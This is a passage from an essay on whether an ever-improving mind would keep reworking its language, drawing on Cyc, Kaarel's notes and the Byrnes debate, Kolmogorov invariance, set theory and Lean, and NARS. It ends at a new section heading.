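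The first version of Cyc used frames. A frame is a record for one thing, with labelled slots for its properties, so the frame for Austin might have a slot "state" with the value "Texas". A slot connects two things, the owner of the frame and the value. That makes it awkward to write that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, which needs three:

Between(austin, dallas, sanAntonio)

Lenat lists other sentences that frames handled badly, including ones with quantifiers ("Every married person married someone"), ones about what somebody believes, and ones about other sentences in the system. The team therefore moved to first-order logic with some second-order extensions.

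They changed two other basic things. At first each assertion carried a number for how certain it was, but dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and small differences in the decimal places decided which rule won. The team replaced the numbers with assertions that held by default, and the program weighed arguments for and against a conclusion. All assertions also went into one common pool at first, but later each belonged to one or more explicit contexts, or microtheories. Lenat concluded from these changes that one "must not shrink from making changes, even fundamental changes", if the system would otherwise lose its future stability.

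Microtheories let Cyc hold assertions that would contradict each other in a single pool. Let p be the sentence that people can usually see each other's noses. Cyc's language has a predicate, ist, for "is true in", so it can store both of these:

ist(daylight, p)

ist(dark, ¬p)

A microtheory can also have its own way of dividing up a subject. Philosophers have never agreed on what time is, and Cyc contained several models of it, each in its own context. Articulation axioms carried assertions from one context to another. When an assertion moved, any assumptions that the two contexts did not share had to move with it. So Cyc could work with incompatible vocabularies without choosing between them, but the names of the contexts, the predicate ist and the articulation axioms all belonged to a single surrounding language.

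By 2010, ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers, had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. In a hierarchy this large, a trained person could need several minutes to decide where a new assertion belonged.

Cyc's staff also found ways to choose a vocabulary that would last. Suppose a program records a gift with a three-place predicate:

Give(john, mary, book1)

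If someone then wants to add that it happened in August, or in the library, the predicate needs a fourth place and then a fifth. Cyc instead followed the philosopher Donald Davidson and treated the event as a thing with a name of its own:

Giving(e) ∧ Giver(e, john) ∧ Receiver(e, mary) ∧ Gift(e, book1)

Now In(e, library) can be added as one more sentence without changing the old records. Function symbols let people write LiquidForm(nitrogen) without adding a new constant for liquid nitrogen. Both devices reduce how often a language needs changing.

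People wrote Cyc's knowledge in a general language for stating claims, but Cyc did most of its reasoning in a growing number of working languages. First-order logic with all these additions is slow to reason in, and Lenat reports that the team gave up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency. They separated what the system knows from how it reasons, and translated the general language into special notations, each with its own fast method of inference. Cyc had two of these notations in 1986, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 the team switched off the most general inference method because Cyc ran faster without it.

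### What became of Cyc

In 2016 Lenat considered Cyc more or less done, apart from knowledge of particular specialities. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get candidates for a clinical study, with a chain of reasoning for each. For this project, the developers had to add information to the knowledge base and create a new interface.

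Most recent accounts are harsher. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), concludes that it failed. Lenat kept predicting a breakthrough in which Cyc would learn by reading and then run its own experiments, but it never came. Liu's history puts Cyc's final size at about 30 million assertions, built with $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That works out to about 15,000 assertions per person-year, up from about 10,000 in the first decade, which is a small gain for a system that was supposed to start gathering knowledge by itself. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse.

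Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, judges it more favorably. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, he credits it with techniques that now affect most people's lives, such as ways of representing context and of reasoning at scale. Lenat wrote in 1995 that nobody knew whether Cyc was necessary and that the answer would come from experience. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* quotes this passage 30 years later and says AI researchers still have no conclusive answer.

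The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which Ian Niles and Adam Pease presented in 2001, was a more modest attempt. It supplied only the most general concepts, under which specialists could add their own. Niles and Pease made it by merging existing ontologies, which conflicted on basic matters. On one view, a block is wholly present at every moment it exists, which makes it a different kind of thing from a process such as its fall. On another view, the block and its fall are both spread out in time and are not fundamentally different. Niles and Pease adopted the first view and included an axiom that nothing is both an object and a process. They conceded that a single comprehensive ontology might be unattainable.

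### Who supplies the meanings?

Cyc's concepts have names such as Philosopher and DeathEvent, which make the system look as though it understands a good deal. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had warned about this in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott's advice was to call it G0034 instead and see whether anyone was still convinced. We can do the same to the covering axiom:

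∀x ∀y (G1(x, y) → ¬G2(y))

The blocks program works exactly as before, so the English words did not affect how it ran and only helped people read the code.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, not just for its users. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would only ever get from characters to more characters. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to the system's own ability to sort what it perceives. A robot that can pick out horses and stripes could then understand "zebra" from a description, as a horse with stripes. If he is right, a robot that retrained its perception would also change the meanings of its words, much as the edit to the camera code changed the meaning of On.

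Terry Winograd, who had written a famous program that talked about blocks, turned against the approach in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), written with Fernando Flores. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. What counts as water depends on why someone is asking, and no list of facts about water would cover every purpose in advance. A programmer who chooses a set of objects, properties and relations also decides what the program cannot represent, and Winograd and Flores argue that the program can never go beyond the limits set by that choice.

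Lenat had answers to some of these objections. Relying on Newell and Simon's hypothesis, he held that a robot body was neither necessary nor sufficient to give a knowledge base its meaning. He also thought that choosing the wrong categories did little harm. He liked to tell of a Japanese project that first divided the world into things with souls and things without, and put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. Its builders simply had to write "trees need water" twice. For problems like the eggplant, Cyc's developers added a context for each common case instead of looking for one general solution.

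That method works for cases that somebody has thought of. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted, because it had a rule that melted bronze is still bronze but no rule that a statue has to keep its shape. The engineers could add the missing rule only after they noticed the mistake. More rules would not answer Harnad either, since any number of axioms can be true of the wrong things, as the reshuffled blocks showed. Newell and Simon's account provides a better answer. On their account, a symbol stands for an object if having the symbol lets the system affect that object or behave in ways that depend on it. By that standard, the symbols in a program connected to a hospital's records stand for the patients to some extent, though only through what doctors type in.

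### Hand-built vocabularies and fixed languages

*Some Relations between Semantically Coupled Languages and Machines* (Davies, 1986) separated two doubts about projects like Cyc, long before anyone could judge Cyc's outcome. The first is the practical doubt that, although existing formal languages might be able to express everything an intelligent machine needs to know, writing it all down would take too many programmers or too much time. The second is that no language of this kind, with a vocabulary limited to that of English, could express it at all.

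Davies makes the second doubt more precise by counting. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. A condition is any non-empty set of states, such as all those in which the robot should stop, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 conditions. Three bits give 8 states and 255 conditions. For a machine with a few hundred thousand bits, any language people have devised for communication can express only a tiny fraction of the conditions. If intelligent action depends on many of the others, the language is inadequate.

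But this count is a stronger objection to human vocabularies than to formal languages. Davies notes that if every state has a name, we can describe any condition by joining the names of its states with "or". A language with one basic sentence for each bit can name every state. Most of the descriptions would be far too long to use, though, and no programmer would know which of them were worth a short name.

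The history of Cyc supports the practical doubt, because after 2,000 person-years of writing, its knowledge was still incomplete by its makers' original standard. It is much weaker evidence for the other doubt. Translating English into Cyc's language remained difficult to the end, but this might be because the language could not express what the sentences conveyed, or only because nobody had built a good enough translator.

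Cyc also never tested whether a system would keep its language if it had the choice. Its vocabulary kept growing, and only its logical core lasted for the three decades after the move away from frames. Cycorp's staff chose to keep that core, and the program never reached the stage where it might have made the choice itself. The move from frames replaced a weak language with a stronger one that could still express everything the old one did, since any slot in a frame can become a two-place predicate, as in State(austin, texas). It does not show that the team, or a better program, would outgrow the stronger one.

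## The argument that an ever-improving mind keeps reworking its language

Kaarel bases the case for unending revision on what thinking is like, rather than on the history of systems such as Cyc. The argument is spread over eight notes of *An Advent of Thought*, published on 17 March 2025 out of a planned 24. Kaarel gives a typical claim in them a probability of at least 0.85, but worries that the claims may all be wrong together. Kaarel credits Sam Eisenstat's ideas most, followed by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's.

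The claim applies only to a mind that keeps improving its thinking indefinitely and still relies on something like language and meaning. So a mind that stops improving is not a counterexample, and neither is the old-style symbolic program or a mind that replaces language with something else.

The argument has four premises:

1. Mathematics is open-ended.
2. If mathematics is open-ended, so is the question of how one should think.
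3. Language and meaning carry much of the weight in thinking, and will go on doing so.
4. Whatever makes up a large part of an open-ended activity is itself open-ended.

So the question of how language should work has no final answer either, and a mind that keeps improving will keep wanting to change its answer.

### What makes an endeavour infinite

Kaarel calls an activity an infinite endeavour if, after any finite amount of progress, more progress remains possible than anyone has made so far. Progress here means meeting new difficulties. Someone who wakes every day in a locked room and gains a little by pressing a button always has more presses ahead than behind, but they present no new challenge, so this is not an infinite endeavour. Kaarel also considers defining an infinite endeavour as one for which no finite method is even close to satisfactory. Pressing the button fails this definition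 too, because "press it every morning" is a perfectly good method.

We can picture progress as collecting pieces of different weights. Infinitely many pieces are not enough to make an endeavour infinite. If they weigh 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is 2, and the first three pieces already make up 1.75 of it. But if they weigh 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows beyond any limit, even though the pieces still shrink towards nothing. Grouping them shows why:

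1/3 + 1/4 > 1/2

1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 > 1/2

The next eight pieces also weigh more than 1/2 together, and so do the sixteen after those. In an infinite endeavour the total weight grows without limit, so the collector never gets near the end.

The weights depend on what one cares about. Kaarel grants that mathematics may be finite for someone who only wants a proof of one particular theorem. A commenter on the essay described a game with an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the last, in which the first puzzle is worth 1/2 point, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The novelty adds up without limit, but the points total 1, and the first ten puzzles are worth 1,023/1,024 of a point, so someone playing for points can soon stop. Kaarel leaves the choice of measure open and relies on an intuitive one, like the one mathematicians have in mind when they say mathematics is infinite.

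A weaker notion might be enough. An endeavour is practically infinite if, however far anyone gets in this universe, more of what matters will remain unsolved than solved. Kaarel thinks this would support the rest of the notes, and that it would probably be enough to say that humans could not come close to finishing in 1,000 years of research. Even the 1,000-year claim would disappoint a designer who wanted to settle a language once and for all, though the revisions could still end at some later point.

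### From mathematics to thinking

Kaarel asserts that mathematics is infinite without arguing for it at length, and admits to being "far from content" with the support the notes provide. The claim is that the theorems, objects and proof ideas still to be found will always be worth more than those already found, not just that there are infinitely many theorems, which is trivial because 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on are all theorems. Mathematics has looked like this for a few thousand years, which is some evidence that it will continue to, but cannot establish that it always will.

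Kaarel raises the objection that there seems to be a finite method for doing mathematics after all. The present state of the universe probably has a finite description, and the universe will probably go on to contain a lot of mathematics, so a finite program that simulated the universe would do mathematics as well as we ever will. Kaarel replies that anything that got very far in mathematics would keep reinventing itself on roughly every level, and so would not be a fixed method, though this notion needs to be made more precise. This reply is largely compatible with a fixed language, because the text of the simulating program would never change. The reinvention would all happen among the mathematicians inside the simulation, so the base language would stay fixed while the working languages built on it kept changing.

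Kaarel extends the argument from mathematics to thinking by considering how mathematics is done. Mathematicians study vector spaces and also use them to prove theorems about other things. An endless supply of worthwhile mathematical objects is therefore, to a large extent, an endless supply of ways to do mathematics. Kaarel thinks mathematical thinking is too similar to other thinking for only one of them to be inexhaustible.

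Kaarel extends this into a loop of implications. Ways of thinking are a kind of technology, so if they have no end, technology has no end either. Mathematics resembles technology and plays a large part in it, so if technology has no end, neither does mathematics. The loop shows at most that the three are all finite or all infinite, so it helps only readers who already think one of them is obviously infinite.

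How much of an endeavour is complete also depends on how its parts are weighted. Kaarel imagines an endeavour that is half tic-tac-toe and half mathematics. Anyone could complete the tic-tac-toe half in an afternoon. Similarly, a mind whose projects rarely needed new mathematics might have almost finished learning how to think for its own purposes, even if mathematics never ends.

### Could one learning algorithm find everything else?

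Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted in the comments that mathematical ideas, strategies for thinking about them, and strategies for choosing strategies are all endless. But he argued that a finite, legible learning algorithm can find all of these, and that the genome builds such an algorithm into the human brain. He doubted that any mathematics is forever beyond humans, except for mundane reasons such as having too few neurons.

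Byrnes expected the reply that no single learning algorithm is best. For example, if you have seen A, B and C occur in that order twice, how strongly should you expect C the next time you see A and then B? Different settings of a learning algorithm give different answers, and the best answer depends on the environment. Byrnes thinks this hardly matters, because a wide range of settings work. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, became far better than any human even though nobody found its ideal settings. If ideal settings had let it reach the same level in 20 million games instead of 40 million, he says, they would have saved about 12 hours.

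In reply, Kaarel questions whether an algorithm present at birth plays the main role, since adults have much more to do mathematics with than evolution gives directly to a fetus. Kaarel thinks it is self-defeating to answer that the original algorithm lets people reprogram themselves into whatever better system exists, because the better system would then play that role. Kaarel does grant that much of what people learn is close to copying other people's ways of thinking, and that pure copying should be finite.

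Byrnes and Kaarel disagree more about learning than about language. Byrnes's learner would also keep acquiring concepts, so its working language would keep changing. But he argues that if many learning algorithms work about equally well, a mind that has one of them gains little by replacing it, which would make the bottom level reflectively stable. AlphaZero is only weak evidence for this, because its designers gave it the rules of each game, so it never had to work out what counted as a move.

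Byrnes also compared his point to Bayesian reasoning, in which the starting probabilities matter less as evidence comes in. Another commenter answered that this works only if the right hypothesis is among those being considered. Suppose a robot wants to know why its towers fall. The chance hypothesis is that each tower has a probability of 1/2 of falling. The weight hypothesis is that a tower falls exactly when a heavy block rests on a light one. If the weight hypothesis is true, every tower doubles the odds in its favour, because the tower's outcome is certain under that hypothesis but has a probability of only 1/2 under the chance hypothesis. Even if the odds start at 1 to 1,000, ten towers bring the hypotheses about level, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But a robot whose only predicates are On and Clear can't state the weight hypothesis. In effect it gives that hypothesis a probability of zero, which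 no number of towers can raise.

So a fixed vocabulary can permanently keep a learner from the truth, which supports Kaarel's argument. Byrnes could answer that a good learner would start with a far richer language, perhaps a general programming language, in which the robot could define weight by how hard its motors work. The commenter doubts that even this would cover everything, since nobody knows whether every hypothesis can be written as a program.

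### Is language the kind of part that has to change?

The premise that language matters to thinking is easy to accept for a symbolic system, which reasons by manipulating expressions. Kaarel points out that people, too, use words to think as well as to communicate, and that people made all of those words. But some parts of a language matter more than others. Writing (a On b) instead of On(a, b) would make little difference to the blocks program, whereas the predicates it uses determine which plans it can consider.

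The premise about parts is more doubtful, because "a large part of thinking" is ambiguous. It could mean a large share of the difficulties that remain, and then the arithmetic is fine, since a tenth of an infinite total is infinite. But it could also mean something that thinkers use all the time while they deal with those difficulties. Everything written in English uses the alphabet, and English literature shows no sign of running out, yet writers don't need to keep reworking the alphabet.

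In a footnote, Kaarel describes a similar case, the choice of axioms for mathematics. This could reasonably be regarded as a finite problem, because almost all of mathematics fits inside standard set theory, and any system with enough room for the structures people want will do. Kaarel thinks that finding axioms for ethics is different, because they would have to be fit to guide action and contain our understanding of the world, which should stay open to new ways of thinking. So something can support an infinite endeavour without changing if it only has to make room for what people build on it, and that may be all a base language has to do.

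According to another comment, rules like Kaarel's also work in reverse. If someone found a language that never needed major changes, we could conclude that language is not a large part of thinking, or that thinking is not infinite. The premises give a reason to expect that nobody will find such a language, but that reason is only as strong as the case for each premise.

### Fixed structure, changing content

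Kaarel also argues against systems that have a fixed structure and only learn new content. One example is a program with a formal language, some axioms and a simple procedure for assigning truth values to more and more sentences. The crudest version goes through all finite strings in order and checks whether each is a proof. When it finds a proof, it marks the proven sentence as true and its negation as false. Another example is a program that has a predetermined framework for modelling the world and fills it in with objects and types of objects.

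According to Kaarel, any such system either gets nowhere without more computation than could fit in our galaxy, or builds so much structure of its own that people who know the original design don't really understand how it works.

The crude procedure fails even in the blocks world. The four-line proof that block b is not clear is 44 symbols long, counting line breaks, and the language has 18 symbols if we allow two variables. There are 18⁴⁴, or about 10⁵⁵, strings of that length. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would take more than 10²⁹ years to check them all.

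A program that applies the inference rules directly finds this proof almost immediately, so a lot depends on how good the fixed procedure is. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, by searching with fixed rules in a fixed language of equations. That counts against the claim that such systems get nowhere, although people had already reduced the conjecture to something simpler for EQP to prove. In the comments, Kaarel gives a probability of 0.93 to the general picture of thinking as endless, but is less sure whether someone could in principle build an understandable system that proves impressive theorems with a realistic amount of computation.

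Kaarel argues that a system that keeps inventing mathematical objects can't think well about them without changing how it thinks, because it has to think in terms of them. A student new to linear algebra translates each problem back into familiar terms, but with practice learns to think directly in vectors and linear maps. So even a system that could only invent objects would already have a way to change how it thinks, and if it got far, it would consist largely of its own inventions.

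This is why knowing the original design isn't enough. Even a cube is easier to specify than to understand, since it takes some work to see that its 24 rotations correspond exactly to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals. The difference is much greater for a system that keeps rebuilding itself. If the blocks program had defined 10,000 predicates in terms of On and Clear, its designers could look up every definition and still not know why it built its towers the way it did. This is a serious concern for anyone who wants a fixed language because it would make a system easy to understand.

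But the dilemma does not require the base language to change. Kaarel says a system that does impressive mathematics could surely arise on a substrate that people understand. Kaarel also expects that humans would want to keep their thinking close to natural language for a long time, and could still develop wild new ways of thinking inside it. One example in the notes is finding the shape you get when you hang a four-dimensional cube from a corner and slice it horizontally through the centre. Hardly anyone can visualise this, but we can work it out with ordinary words and a little arithmetic. Each corner has four coordinates, all 0 or 1, and its height depends only on their sum. The slice is halfway down, where the sum is 2. Six corners have that sum, and they are the corners of an octahedron.

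### Probabilities over one clear language

Another way to keep a language fixed would be to give every sentence an exact meaning and express everything unclear as a probability that some sentence is true. Kaarel predicts that this project would fail, because there are probably many different useful ways to be confused. A mind forced into this form would, if it got very far, recreate other kinds of confusion within that form. Kaarel accepts that probabilities are useful for fairly clear statements, such as those people bet on in prediction markets.

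The leaning block illustrates the problem. If the light is bad, the robot may be unsure whether the blue block is on the red one. Then it makes sense to give On(c, a) a probability of 0.5, and a better look will settle the matter. But suppose the robot can see clearly that the blue block is leaning on the red one, and nobody has decided whether leaning counts as being "on". A better look won't help, and nobody could settle a bet on On(c, a).

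A defender of the project could replace On with two exact predicates, one for resting on top and one that also covers leaning, and have the robot assign each a probability of being the meaning its designers intended. This handles any meaning somebody has thought to list, but if nobody has thought of magnets, the list will not cover a block that a magnet holds just above another. The robot could add a predicate for this when the need arose. Its language would then be exact at every moment but would change over time. Kaarel's prediction is therefore plausible for a fixed working vocabulary, but less convincing for a fixed base language rich enough to define magnetic support once someone has thought of it.

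### Would the mind want to change?

Even if all four premises are true and a better language is always available, a mind might not adopt it, because changing languages takes work. Suppose successive revisions would gain 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the work of translating old records and checking the result is equivalent to a loss of 1/10 each time. The eleventh revision would gain only 1/11, so a mind that considers revisions one at a time will stop after ten, even though the total possible gain has no limit.

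The mind can do better if it can make many changes at once with the effort of one. Revisions 11 to 20 together gain about 0.67, well over the 1/10 needed to justify that effort. Since the total gain is unlimited, a large enough batch will always be worth the effort, so the mind will keep revising its language in larger and larger batches. If the gains were 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, however, all the revisions after the fifth would together gain only 1/16, and no further batch would be worth the effort. So whether a mind will want to rework its language depends on how much effort revisions take as well as how much they could gain. Kaarel acknowledges that a careful economic analysis of the future of thinking is still missing, and that it might show thinking eventually slowing down relative to other activities.

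The mind also has to want what better thinking would bring. Kaarel grants that some minds might not, such as one content to launch simple probes that turn planets into diamond, but considers such values strange and unlikely. Kaarel thinks almost any other values would give a mind reason to become more capable at every stage. This is an important assumption, and notes 9 to 18, which were to deal with values, had not appeared when the first eight came out.

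A mind may not be able to see in advance what it would gain from changing its language. In *kh s shortform*, Kaarel (writing as kh) argues that a distant human future would contain projects whose worth we can't yet see, and that it takes more and more thought to tell whether such a future is going well. The blocks program has a milder version of this problem. It can't describe the benefit of keeping heavy blocks off light ones, because it has no word for weight. But it can record that its towers fall more often than it predicted, and try new predicates until its predictions improve. The program would have no such reason to change its language if a better one brought only benefits that its present standards don't register.

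Even a mind that wants to change has reason to go slowly. In a note on safe self-improvement, Kaarel advises a self-improving mind to replace small parts one by one, and to leave behind an earlier version that can examine each change and undo it. Small steps can still add up to an almost complete change. If each revision replaces a random one per cent of a vocabulary, fewer than one per cent of the original words will be left after 500 revisions. Kaarel also guesses that the arrangements for reviewing changes must remain open to editing, or they will eventually become "a stupid broken formality". If that is right, any language in which the earlier version states its checks would have to remain open to editing too.

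### New words and new meanings

Endless new content does not by itself require new semantics. There are infinitely many theorems about the natural numbers, and people can state them with a few symbols. One commenter on the essay remarked that an infinite collection of one kind of thing can be relatively tractable.

Mathematicians do keep adding concepts, and Kaarel describes how they often do it by turning an activity into an object of study. People counted and measured things, and came to treat numbers as objects. They calculated with numbers, and came to treat functions, which take one number to another, as objects too. Then they began to add functions together and to study whole spaces of them. Most of this growth left the older language intact. The sum of two functions, for instance, has this definition:

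(f + g)(x) = f(x) + g(x)

The plus sign on the left has a new use, but the old use on the right explains it, and the meaning of 2 + 3 = 5 hasn't changed.

Kaarel expects major reworking, which suggests that old words would have to change too. The notes give the concept of existence as an example. A thinker might ask what it needs this concept for, look at cases where its actions depend on the concept, and find ways to handle those cases that rely on it less. The blocks program could do something similar with Clear, which it uses both for "has nothing on top" and for "is safe to build on". If it encountered a block with a free but sloping top, it would have reason to separate the two meanings, perhaps by keeping Clear for one and introducing a new word for the other.

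It is uncertain how often old words would need this treatment, and one of Kaarel's images suggests that any given word might need it less over time. Kaarel imagines a blob of understanding that expands into a space with infinitely many dimensions, and objects to picturing a mind as converging on some final state, as people may do when they talk about reflective stability. In a high-dimensional ball, almost all the volume is close to the surface. The outer tenth of the radius contains 27 per cent of the volume in three dimensions, and more than 99.99 per cent in a hundred. Most of what the mind has reached at any time is therefore near the edge, where its understanding is still confused. But as the blob grows, each point ends up deeper inside, and the mind understands it more firmly. If words behave like these points, On and Clear would eventually settle, even though most of the vocabulary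 would always be new enough to need more work.

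## The reply that one fixed language can express every other

People who want to keep one language forever can accept this picture of a growing vocabulary. Suppose designers give a program a universal language, which can express any computation that any other programming language can. To adopt a better language, the program writes an interpreter, which is a program that reads expressions in the new language and carries them out. It can then reason in the new language while the interpreter runs in the old one. However often the program does this, it never has to replace the original language.

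The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a machine that can imitate any other machine of its type when given that machine's description. Python and CakeML are universal in this sense, apart from the limits of memory. The blocks language isn't, since it can't even express "somewhere above".

### What a mind would save by changing its base

A theorem about the lengths of programs limits what a mind could gain by replacing a universal base language. Let U and V be universal computers, each with its own language, and let x be any string of symbols, such as a table of planetary positions. The Kolmogorov complexity of x on U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. According to the invariance theorem,

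K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c depends on U and V but not on x.

Müller gives a version of the short proof in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Because U is universal, some string i makes it treat whatever comes after i exactly as V would. Let p be the shortest program that makes V print x. Given i followed by p, U prints x too, so the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than i and p together. The constant c is therefore the length of i, the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V exchanged, usually with a different constant.

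The theorem's bound is very loose for short strings. Suppose the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, a little over a kilobyte. A description that takes 1,000,000 bits on V takes at most 1,010,000 on U, only 1 per cent more, but a description that takes 50 bits on V might take 10,050 on U, about 200 times as many.

However, a mind with many short records needs only one copy of the interpreter. If it stores 20,000 records of 50 bits each in V's language, they take up 1,000,000 bits, and the interpreter adds only 10,000. Making V the base language would save those 10,000 bits once, but the mind would have to rewrite everything that still ran directly on U. This is the best reason to think that a universal base could be reflectively stable, since a mind free to replace it might calculate the saving and decide that the change wasn't worth making.

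The theorem is only about length, though, and an interpreter may need dozens of steps to carry out one step of the program it is running. Even before CakeML's designers added Eval, a CakeML program could have contained an interpreter for CakeML, but Eval lets it compile new code to machine code, which runs much faster. They therefore revised a language that could already express every computation, and a mind that needs to run faster might revise its base language for the same reason.

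### Set theory and Lean

Mathematics has had a base language of this sort for about a century. The signature of set theory contains a single predicate, ∈, which means "is a member of", and mathematicians define everything else from it. For example, this formula describes x as the empty set:

∀y ¬(y ∈ x)

We can use the empty set as the number 0, the set {0} as 1, the set {0, 1} as 2, and so on. The set {{x}, {x, y}} can serve as the ordered pair (x, y), because two such sets are equal only if they have the same first item and the same second item. We can then treat a relation as a set of pairs, as the interpretations of On did. Functions, real numbers and curved spaces take more work to define but need no new symbols. Even a formal language can be built from sets, since its formulas are finite sequences and its interpretations are sets. Anyone who invents a new language can therefore describe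 its grammar and semantics in the language of set theory.

A few subjects are hard to fit into this arrangement. For example, some mathematicians want to reason about collections as big as the collection of all sets, which is too big to be a set. They usually do this by adding axioms that supply larger sets, which changes the theory but not the language. They also add axioms because the standard ones leave some questions open, as Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies.

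Hardly anyone does mathematics in this language directly. Adrian Mathias calculated in 2002 that in the system of the French group Bourbaki, the definition of the number 1 would take more than four trillion symbols to write without abbreviations. Mathematicians rely on the fact that such a translation exists.

Lean, a program for checking proofs, routinely does this translation. People and AI systems write proofs in a convenient notation, and Lean expands them into a much plainer language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks every step. The kernel's logic is a theory of types, which serves as a foundation for mathematics, as set theory does, and needs only three further axioms for ordinary mathematics. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains more than 200,000 theorems, and each new definition expands into terms that the kernel can already check. Nobody has to trust the tools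 that found a proof, because the kernel will reject a faulty proof.

Lean has also checked major results that AI systems produced. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* reported that month that the paper comes with a formalisation of the exponent in Lean. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* reported that an AI-generated disproof of that conjecture, which concerns short paths along the edges of many-dimensional solids, passed Lean's checks in the same month. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades, and Lean's existing logic was enough to express the answers.

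Lean's designers rewrote it as Lean 4 because they wanted a system that was faster and easier to extend, much as CakeML's designers did. Lean 4 has a different notation, and its kernel directly handles some kinds of definition that the old kernel needed translated. By 2023, volunteers had moved about a million lines of Mathlib to Lean 4, using a program that produced a first draft, although Lean 3 could already express this mathematics.

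### NARS, where experience sets the meanings

In Lean, a word keeps the meaning its definition gives it. The computer scientist Pei Wang has spent decades working on NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), which has a fixed grammar but lets meanings change. Wang assumes that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or time, so any belief in NARS can be revised.

The basic sentence of Narsese, the language of NARS, has the form S → P (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018, *Self in NARS, an AGI System*). The arrow means "is a kind of", as in raven → bird, not "if … then". Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, defines the meaning of a term by its relations to other terms. That meaning consists of the term's extension and its intension. The extension of "bird" contains every term that the system knows as a kind of bird, such as "raven". Its intension contains every term that the system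 knows birds to be a kind of, such as "animal".

Truth also depends on experience. Evidence for S → P comes from the terms in the extension of S and those in the intension of P. A term in the extension of S counts in favour if it also belongs to the extension of P, and against if it doesn't. Likewise, a term in the intension of P counts in favour only if it belongs to the intension of S. Let w⁺ be the amount of favourable evidence and w the total amount. Each sentence then has a frequency f and a confidence c:

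f = w⁺/w

c = w/(w + k)

The constant k stands for a fixed amount of evidence that may arrive in the near future, and Wang normally sets it to 1. If the system has tested "ravens are black things" 10 times and it held 9 times, f is 0.9 and c is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it had held in 90 of 100 tests, f would still be 0.9, but c would be about 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, however much evidence the system collects.

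The table shows what happens to the term "bird" over three lessons. The first two use examples from Wang's paper. The third uses swans, an example that is not from the paper but follows the same rules.

| Lesson | New or revised belief | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells the system that birds are animals | bird → animal | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ravens are birds, and they are black | bird → black-thing | 1 | 0.5 |
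| Swans are birds, and they are not black | bird → black-thing | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Before the first lesson, "bird" has no meaning in NARS. The user's sentence, with a confidence of 0.8, gives it a little meaning by linking it to "animal". Ravens then provide one piece of evidence that birds are black, so the positive evidence (w⁺) and the total evidence (w) are both 1, and the confidence is 1/2. Swans provide one piece of evidence against, which raises w to 2 and leaves w⁺ at 1. "Black thing" is now only half in the intension of "bird", and the extension of "bird" has gained both ravens and swans.

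Wang's semantics leaves little room to call this a change of belief rather than a change of meaning, because a term's meaning is made up of the system's beliefs about it. Most people would make that distinction. They would say that a child who sees a swan for the first time learns something about birds, but that the word "bird" means what it did before. NARS does keep a fixed rule for getting from experience to meaning, similar to the fixed convention that turned each arrangement of blocks into a set of pairs for On.

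Wang and colleagues say that NARS can't modify the grammar of Narsese, its rules of inference, the basic routines that manage its memory and determine what it thinks about next, or the set of operations it can perform on its own thoughts. The meaning of the arrow is also fixed, since Wang defines it by two properties: every term is a kind of itself, and if ravens are birds and birds are animals, then ravens are animals. Everything outside this core can change without limit. Even the meaning of the term SELF, which begins with the system's built-in abilities, may eventually become unrecognisable.

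They also have a reason for keeping the core fixed. Proposals for more radical self-modification, they argue, usually make two unrealistic assumptions: that a system can be sure a change will improve it, and that it has the resources to work this out. A system free to change its own core might accept this argument and leave the core alone, so the argument is relevant to reflective stability even though NARS can't change its core. But the argument shows only that such a system couldn't be certain a change would be an improvement. NARS acts on uncertain beliefs about everything else, and it could in principle try a new rule of inference on a copy of itself and compare the results.

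Wang and colleagues forbid NARS to change its core, but they have kept extending it themselves. In Wang's 2004 description, users give the system statements and questions. The 2018 version also accepts goals, and its language has ways to describe the system's own actions and the order of events in time.

### Can learning add to what a mind can express?

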